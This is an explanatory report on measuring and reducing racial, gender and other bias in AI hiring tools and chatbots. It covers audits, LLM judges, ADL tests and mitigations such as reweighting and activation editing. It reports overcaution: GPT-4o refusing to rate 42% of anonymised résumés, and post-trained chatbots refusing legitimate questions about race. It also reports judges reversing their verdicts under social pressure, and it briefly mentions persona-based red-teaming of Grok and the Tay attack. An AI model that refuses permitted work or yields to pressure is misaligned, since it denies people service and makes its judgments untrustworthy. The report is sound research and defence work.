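A tool that gives everyone the same score has a perfect impact ratio but is useless for choosing between candidates. Webster looked for this problem in the free versions of eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Some services offered both a fast and a slower version, so he tested 13 variants in all. He asked each variant to rate three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100, either with a name that suggested a Black, Hispanic or White man or woman, or with no name.

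The biases had no consistent direction. Gemini's fast version, for example, scored the weakest résumé lower with a name from any of the six groups than with no name. The penalty ranged from 8 points for White women to 24 for Hispanic women. An audit that compared only Hispanic men with White men would have found a gap of about four points and missed the much larger penalty that both received.

Grok 3 looked almost unbiased because, on two of the three résumés, every group's average score matched that of the nameless version. Webster then scored each résumé for the other two jobs. The table shows the results for a human resources manager's job.

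| Résumé | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Bank team manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

He also wrote two résumés for a finance director's job from candidates who had worked only in the service industry. One used financial terms absurdly, for example by mentioning overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave it 92 and the plain version 15. GPT-4o gave both low scores and identified the padded one as satirical or incoherent.

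Grok could tell some candidates apart, since it gave the plain résumé only 15, and all 13 variants distinguished the three original résumés when each was submitted for its own job. Grok seems to have rewarded business vocabulary regardless of whether the experience suited the job. Webster tested consumer chatbots from 2025, so his results may not apply to commercial screening tools. However, he cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues in which two commercial personality-prediction tools gave different results when irrelevant details changed, such as the résumé's file format.

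Webster recommends testing competence alongside bias. Local Law 144 does not require this, so a tool that assigns scores almost at random could pass its audit with ratios close to 1.

### Prompt sets and adversarial testing

To test a chatbot for racist text, researchers usually start with a prompt set, which is a fixed list of questions or sentence openings, such as RealToxicityPrompts. Every model gets the same prompts, so their results can be compared. But a fixed list covers few of the situations that come up with real users, and developers can train their models to do well on a public list.

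A chatbot that gives no racist replies in testing may still give them on rare occasions. If n independent prompts produce no racist replies, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 such prompts, the limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 racist replies per million.

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke a bad reply and change their approach when one attempt fails. Testers can find problems that nobody thought to list, such as Grok writing abuse when asked to adopt a persona. The number of failures they find depends on their skill and patience, so it is a poor predictor of what ordinary users will encounter. Microsoft stress-tested Tay before its launch but missed the attack that later succeeded.

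### Toxicity classifiers and model judges

Testers also have to decide which replies are racist. A toxicity classifier can score millions of them automatically, but when racist replies are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more non-racist replies than racist ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are racist, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 900 racist replies and 9,990 non-racist ones, so about 8% of the replies it flags are racist.

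Classifiers overrate the toxicity of African American English and of text that mentions minorities. A chatbot that discusses racism or replies to a user in dialect can therefore be rated more toxic than one that does neither.

Classifiers also miss racism in polite or coded language, such as the neo-Nazi code 1488, which contains no abusive word. This may be one reason the classifier used on Grok's replies found no attacks on any group.

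A language model used as a judge can process the question, the reply and a written definition of racism together, which helps it detect racism in coded language. However, its verdicts can be unstable. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models on 14 judging tasks. Repeating the request or making a trivial change to it altered 2–9% of verdicts. Scripted objections changed 25–71%, depending on the model, and objections generated by another model changed 62–91%. Where the correct answer was known, the changes were mostly for the worse.

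One task used 100 items from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about different groups. When the judges had to answer "toxic" or "benign", they changed 25% of their verdicts after being falsely told that other reviewers disagreed, and 69% after a model argued with them.

The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure, so these rates are probably higher than for typical text. Judges in a benchmark normally give a verdict without anyone arguing with them, so the 2–9% is more relevant to published scores. The higher figures matter for a moderation system that lets users dispute its decisions.

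The results also depend on the choice of judge and scoring rules. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, changing only these could more than triple the share of the same replies rated as misaligned.

### The Anti-Defamation League's tests

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used people and AI judges for its AI Index. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. The prompts included survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret.

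The evaluators scored whether a model produced harmful ideas and whether it recognised and countered them. A model scored higher if it refused a harmful request and explained why, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. Claude came first with 80 out of 100 and Grok came last with 21. All six models had weaknesses, and one wrote a video script that blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every economic collapse.

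On average, the models did worst at summarising documents, partly because some summarised the case for an antisemitic theory without saying that the theory was harmful. That is a serious fault if the reader takes the summary as fact. But a historian who asked for a plain summary of a propaganda leaflet might not want a rebuttal, so a low score can reflect both dangerous replies and replies that only did what the user asked.

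The definition of antisemitism is more controversial. The index has separate categories for anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist content and combines them in an overall score. Critics, including some Jewish groups, have long accused ADL of treating opposition to Zionism or Israeli policy as antisemitism. Most of this dispute does not apply to the anti-Jewish category, which covers claims such as Holocaust denial. The models generally did better in that category.

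The method also affects the ranking. In an earlier project, *Generating Hate*, the ADL asked four models 8,600 times each how far they agreed with various statements. It concluded that GPT and Claude showed the most anti-Israel bias, yet Claude later came first in the index. Newer versions of the models may explain some of the change, but the tasks also differed, with models rating their agreement with statements in the first project and countering conspiracy theories in the second.

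For *Lost in Translation* (2026), the ADL tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026 with questions in English and Persian about antisemitism and the war in Iran. The ADL reports that all four were less willing in Persian than in English to identify and reject antisemitism. When asked whether American behaviour towards Iran was "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English but mostly discussed national interests and strategy in Persian. In English, Grok firmly rejected the idea that Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", but one of its Persian replies said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

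ADL suggests that the models learned from fewer texts that explain and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is also a common insult, so it may have appeared often in their training data without any comment on its meaning. That would not explain why the Persian answers were also shorter and less up to date. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian.

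This study did not score the replies numerically. The researchers translated the Persian replies with Gemini, used GPT-4.1 to summarise the main themes, and then read all the replies themselves. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20. Translation could have softened or sharpened some phrases, and the study does not count how many replies failed in each language. It also reports a total of 800 replies, but putting eight prompts to four models ten times each in two languages gives 640.

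ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, although native speakers reviewed the prompts and findings. The missing links are the strongest evidence that Persian speakers got worse service, because they do not depend on that framework or on the translation. The evidence on antisemitism consists of selected examples, which show that a model can reject a slur in one language and miss it in another, but not how often this happens.

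## How bias is reduced

An audit can show that a tool treats groups differently without showing how to fix the problem. Developers can change the training data, the training process or the way employers use the scores. An employer that rents a tool usually controls only the text it submits and what it does with the result.

### Removing names and traits

The simplest remedy is to hide the applicant's name, sex and photograph before the tool scores the application. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested removing names from 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They first gave each résumé 12 male and 12 female names in turn and had five language models rate the candidate from 1 to 10. The models rated women 0.16 points higher than men on average. When software replaced the names with a placeholder, the women's advantage almost disappeared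 in the four models that completed the test.

That result was nearly guaranteed, because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so the models received identical text once it was removed. Removing names from real résumés takes away a strong cue with little downside, but it does not make an application anonymous, because other clues remain. In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, models identified the intended sex from nameless résumés with an F1 score of at least 0.91, mainly from hobbies and activities.

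The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to rate 42% of the résumés with a placeholder. If a screening system counted each refusal as a rejection, applicants would lose interviews because of a measure meant to protect them. A neutral label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid the problem, but the researchers did not test one.

An employer that hides race and sex from its tool still has to record them elsewhere for audits.

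### Reweighting the training data

Developers can also make some past decisions count for more than others in training. Kamiran and Calders proposed a standard version of this in 2012, which Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, lists among the main ways to intervene before training. Each applicant gets this weight:

Weight = (group's share of applicants × outcome's share of applicants) ÷ share of applicants with both

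In the earlier dance example, recruiters interviewed 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Women made up 50% of applicants, 30% of all applicants got an interview, and 10% of all applicants were women who got one. The weight for those women is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5.

| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Men rejected | 600 | 1.17 | 700 |
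| Women interviewed | 200 | 1.50 | 300 |
| Women rejected | 800 | 0.88 | 700 |

With these weights, the interview rate is 30% for both dancers and everyone else, so a model trained on the hobby would no longer score dancers lower. The weights achieve this without anyone identifying dance as a proxy.

Reweighting assumes that equal interview rates would have been right, which was true in the example but may not be in real records. It also can't correct the recruiters' choice of individuals. If they interviewed the wrong 200 women, reweighting makes the model learn more from those mistakes. It also provides no outcomes for the people they rejected. An employer can get those only by interviewing some of them, for example by selecting with an uncertainty bonus.

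Rebalanced data can make a biased model look fair. According to Webster, the models in Sariola and colleagues' age-discrimination study passed the usual tests after the researchers equalised the groups' success rates in the data. In some conditions, correcting the biased labels reversed the direction of the measured discrimination.

### Constraining the model

Another approach changes what the training program tries to minimise:

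Total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. At zero, the model in the dance example gives dancers 23.3% and everyone else 32.9%. With a very large λ, it gives everyone 30%, which removes the gap but makes the score useless, because dance was its only input. A model with more inputs can often rely on other inputs that predict the outcome almost as well and differ less between groups.

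In a variant called adversarial debiasing, developers train a second model to predict the applicant's sex or race from the first model's output. They penalise the first model whenever the prediction is right.

Vendors have a legal incentive to reduce bias. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that every vendor in its sample that made concrete claims about removing bias referred to the four-fifths rule. When a model has many inputs, a vendor can often find another that is nearly as accurate and has a smaller disparity between groups. If an employer ignores such a model, a plaintiff can cite it as the less discriminatory alternative needed to win a disparate impact case.

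The best evidence from real applicants is discouraging. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that scored people on computer games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The company aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers who inspected seven confirmed that it had constrained them during training to reduce bias. Across all positions from 2018 to 2022, its software still recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

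Pooling the positions hid disparities that appeared when the researchers examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

A possible explanation is that a model can pass a test on the vendor's reference data and still fail on the people who apply for a particular job. The study did not include unconstrained models for comparison, so the constraints may have reduced the disparities without eliminating them. But a vendor's promise to remove bias in training does not replace checking the results for each job.

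### Different cut-offs for different groups

An employer can set a different pass mark for each group without changing the model. In the earlier example of cut-offs, men averaged 50 and women 48, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A pass mark of 60 for men and 58 for women would select 15.9% of each group. The employer needs the model's scores and the applicants' sex, but not access to the model itself.

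Narla tested a common program for choosing such cut-offs, using data from fields including lending, criminal justice and education, but not hiring. The program narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was already below 5 points. A small gap may be mostly due to chance, and fitting cut-offs to chance differences can create a real gap.

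The five failures among the large gaps may result more from measurement than from the method. Each one reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on data the model had not trained on.

The program also chose randomly between cut-offs for some people, so identical runs gave different results until Narla made each run use the same sequence of random numbers. An employer would find it hard to explain to an applicant that she had lost an interview because of a random choice.

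### Why equal selection and equal error rates conflict

Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job. The difference might come from where the employer advertised rather than any general difference between men and women. A tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are the same for men and women.

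| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Total selected | 56 | 44 |

The impact ratio is 44 ÷ 56 = 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule. Algebra shows why no adjustment can equalise both the selection rates and the error rates. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people selected, and f the share of unqualified people selected.

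Selection rate = tq + f(1 − q) = f + q(t − f)

Suppose a tool selects the same share t of qualified applicants in both groups, and the same share f of unqualified applicants. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of each group that are qualified, the groups' selection rates differ by (q₁ − q₂)(t − f). With q₁ − q₂ = 0.2 and t − f = 0.6, the difference is 12 percentage points. It is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the tool selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports this result, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar one for average scores.

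Even a perfectly accurate tool would face this conflict. If it had to select 50 men and 50 women, it would reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women, an error rate of 10% in each group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that when selection rates are equal, at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in q between the groups, which is 10% here.

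The argument depends on knowing who is qualified. If the employer's records underrate women, the true values of q may be equal, and equal selection could then be the more accurate rule.

### The legal risk

If the pass mark were 60 for men and 58 for women, a man who scored 59 would be rejected and a woman who scored 58 would get an interview. This is disparate treatment, because the employer would be treating applicants differently based on their sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also specifically forbids employers to use different pass marks on employment tests, or to adjust the scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

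In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) calls the result a hiring paradox, since an employer risks a disparate impact claim if it leaves a disparity alone and a disparate treatment claim if it corrects the disparity by race.

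The most accurate way to equalise selection rates is generally to set a separate cut-off for each group. Constraining a model during training is probably legally safer, because the finished model can apply one rule to everyone. Legal scholars still disagree about how far developers may use race or sex to design that rule.

### Telling a language model to ignore race and sex

An employer that uses a commercial language model can't reweight the model's training data, but it can add an anti-bias instruction to the prompt. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average advantage for women fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that chance could easily explain. The researchers tested only one wording, so a different instruction might work better. But all four anti-bias instructions that Karvonen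 and Marks tried had proved unreliable once the prompt described a real company.

Asking a model to explain its verdict does not reliably reduce bias. Tan and colleagues found that it could increase disparities in some models. In the older models tested by Gerszberg and colleagues, neither a request for reasons nor a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, so an employer who does this might change who gets an interview without making the process fairer.

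### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the numbers inside the model. Their method, affine concept editing, relies on the finding that a model often represents a trait such as race as a direction in its activations. At each layer of the model, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on short texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White candidates, and average the activations for each. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
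2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that naturally variable numbers don't dominate: d = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ σ.
3. Scale the result to length one: u = d ÷ |d|. This is the direction that separates the groups.
4. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.
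5. When the model reads a résumé, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of one, and the group averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along this direction, so the midpoint is 3.9. A new activation of (5, 3) lies at 5.4, which is 1.5 past the midpoint. The method subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (4.1, 1.8), which lies at 3.9.

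The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer and every position in the text. The method moves all applicants to the same midpoint, so it doesn't give one group extra points. It changes the activation only along the race and sex directions.

With the edit, the gaps in four open models were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Without it, the gap in one model had reached 11 points. Although the researchers took the directions from artificial paragraphs, the edit worked on real résumés. It also reduced the bias when only the applicant's college suggested their race.

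Setting the projection to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting it to zero, a simpler method, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

The edit requires access to the model's internals. An employer can apply it to a downloaded model but not to GPT-4o or Claude through their ordinary paid services, although the companies that own those models could. The study covered only race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women), so it doesn't show whether the method works for age or disability. Karvonen and Marks also cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose different editing method halved the bias in smaller models but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

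### Recruiters and software working together

A human reviewer can correct a biased tool or copy its bias. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly copied the bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found a better result at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy.

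The portal hides names, photographs, birth dates and gender from the recruiters. Since 2023 it has also shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip before searching manually. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies and compared how often men and women with suitable qualifications appeared on each list. The recruiters' own searches were fairer than the software's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations before searching manually.

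The results may differ from those of Wilson's experiment because the Danish recruiters added candidates of their own, whereas Wilson's participants chose from a fixed set. But the recruiters also decided when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. The vacancies in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways that affected fairness, so the study can't prove that the combination caused the improvement. It is still useful evidence that human review can help when recruiters have the time and tools to look for other candidates.

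Repairing the model can also miss bias elsewhere in the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited seven stages of hiring at a public employment agency in Barcelona, including the candidate data, the software's matching and the employers' decisions. The audit found that unfairness could arise from how these stages interact. The agency lacked key information about how its vendor's software matched people to jobs, so it could not have repaired that stage by itself.

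### Cleaning a chatbot's training text

Chatbot developers can start by removing toxic text before pretraining. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), cleaning a training corpus made the resulting models substantially less toxic, with little effect on their performance at other tasks. Their text was slightly worse, and heavier cleaning could make it more formulaic or remove the sarcasm and emotion of the original.

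Filtering training text early is attractive because later training on clean text doesn't fully erase what a model has learned, as Gehman and colleagues found with GPT-2.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic documents out of the training data made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. This is a serious drawback if the developer wants the chatbot to moderate comments or notice that a user is leading it towards a racist reply.

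Filters also remove harmless writing about minorities. A block list, for example, can't distinguish an insult from a news report or a memoir. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. Among these, the block list used for C4, the collection whose filter removed so much African American English, flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender.

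### When toxic training text helped

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, questioned whether developers should filter toxic text at all. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, from none to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic:

- An instruction to be respectful and unbiased.
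- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse replies.
- Steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity.

The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
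|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it. After every treatment in the table, it was less toxic. With steering, the benefit peaked when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, then declined at higher shares.

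The researchers' explanation is that a model stores concepts as directions in its activations, and some of these overlap because there are more concepts than separate directions. If the training data contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the direction for something harmless, such as informal speech. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, moving an activation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informality. More examples of toxic text can give toxicity a more distinct direction, which developers can suppress with less damage. A toy model behaved this way, and simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of the Olmo model trained with 4chan text.

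Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the 4chan model. A fairer comparison is between the weakly steered 4chan model and the strongly steered clean model, which lost more general ability. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen (16.3 against 19.8) but more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 13.3). Its advantage therefore holds only for some treatments and tests.

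The experiment also used a model far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and the toxicity classifier that scored the replies may have missed polite racism.

Filtering training data works better for some problems than for others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, even when people later tampered with the model, and contrasts this with weaker results for toxicity. A model can't easily reconstruct scientific facts it never read, but it can form racist sentences from mostly ordinary words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly argues that a model that has hardly seen medical terms can easily learn to refuse medical questions, while refusing toxic content is harder to learn because the model will have met the same words in harmless contexts.

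The case for filtering is strongest when a developer releases a pretrained model for anyone to download, because users may skip the treatments, and the untreated 4chan model was the most toxic of all. If only the developer can modify a chatbot, keeping a limited amount of toxic text may be better. Developers can also add good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which did not study racism, found that adding artificial documents about AI systems that behave well improved models more than removing discussion of AI systems that behave badly.

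### Post-training and over-correction

Post-training is the main reason that ordinary chatbots rarely produce open racism, but it can also change a model's decisions in ways its developers did not intend. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pretrained models with their post-trained versions on candidate profiles that stated sex, race and disability. This comparison tests Gao and colleagues' explanation of why newer models favour Black and female applicants, which they had not tested directly.

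In one study, post-training made the advantages for women and for Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Overall, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

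These multiples are less dramatic than they look, because the pretrained models barely responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications. Post-training made the weight of every qualification roughly three to five times as large, so the disability penalty grew less than the influence of skills and experience did. But the final decisions were unequal, and those are what an employer cares about.

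The researchers suggest that the training examples explain why disabled people fared worse. In the safety data for Olmo 3, whose developers publish their training data, examples that argued for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This is only a correlation in one family of models, but it suggests that developers can't expect correcting one kind of prejudice to correct the others. Fine-tuning on matched dialect pairs, which targeted a single bias, also had mixed results.

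Post-training can also teach a chatbot to avoid the subject of race altogether. It might then refuse to explain a segregation law to a student, or to help a worker who thinks her employer discriminated against her. Developers can reduce this risk by including difficult but legitimate questions in the training examples and counting refusals of such questions as errors when they test the model.

### System prompts and checks before posting

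A system prompt is the quickest thing to change, which is why xAI's repairs to Grok in July 2025 included deleting and rewriting instructions. But the effect of an instruction is hard to predict. In the experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, telling the clean model to be respectful reduced toxicity by nine points on one set of prompts and barely reduced it on the other. The model, Olmo-1B, follows instructions poorly, so a modern chatbot would probably respond better, but its developer still has to test the instruction in hostile conversations.

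A company can also have a second model, called a guardrail, check each reply before the user sees it. The guardrail can block any racist reply it detects, whatever the cause, but it also blocks legitimate replies that it wrongly flags.

Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails on the flagged web sentences. All three marked sentences about transgender people as unsafe more often than sentences about other people. Meta's Llama-Guard marked 96% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans as unsafe, compared with 26% for other regions. Two students who read a sample would have kept 91% of the sentences that the guardrails flagged. These figures overstate the errors on ordinary chatbot replies, because the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed and the sentences came from websites. They still show that a guardrail can block acceptable text about the groups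 it is supposed to protect.

The guardrails also often disagreed with one another. Two companies that buy different guardrails will block different replies, even if both say they prohibit hate speech. A company can limit the damage by sending doubtful replies to a stricter check or asking the chatbot to try again instead of refusing outright.

### Staged release and rapid withdrawal

Some faults will get through every check, so a developer can release a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a day and an update makes one in 100,000 of them racist. A full release would produce about 100 racist replies a day, and a release to 1% of users about one. Over three days, the smaller release would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, though somebody would still have to notice it.

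Testing a chatbot with a limited group of users can reveal random faults, but it does not work against organised attacks. A trial of Tay among a few thousand friendly users might never have attracted anyone from 4chan. Microsoft's experience with its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce did not reveal the weakness that users found in Tay within a day. A company needs adversarial testers in the trial group as well as ordinary users.

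Withdrawing a chatbot quickly limits the harm once an attack succeeds. Microsoft's Tay posted about 6,000 tweets for each hour it was left running. A company can restore an earlier system prompt almost immediately, and an earlier model nearly as fast if it has kept one running. It also needs someone on duty with the authority to switch the chatbot off, and a way to stop the chatbot posting in public while engineers find the cause. Deleting the posts afterwards does not remove copies that other people have made.
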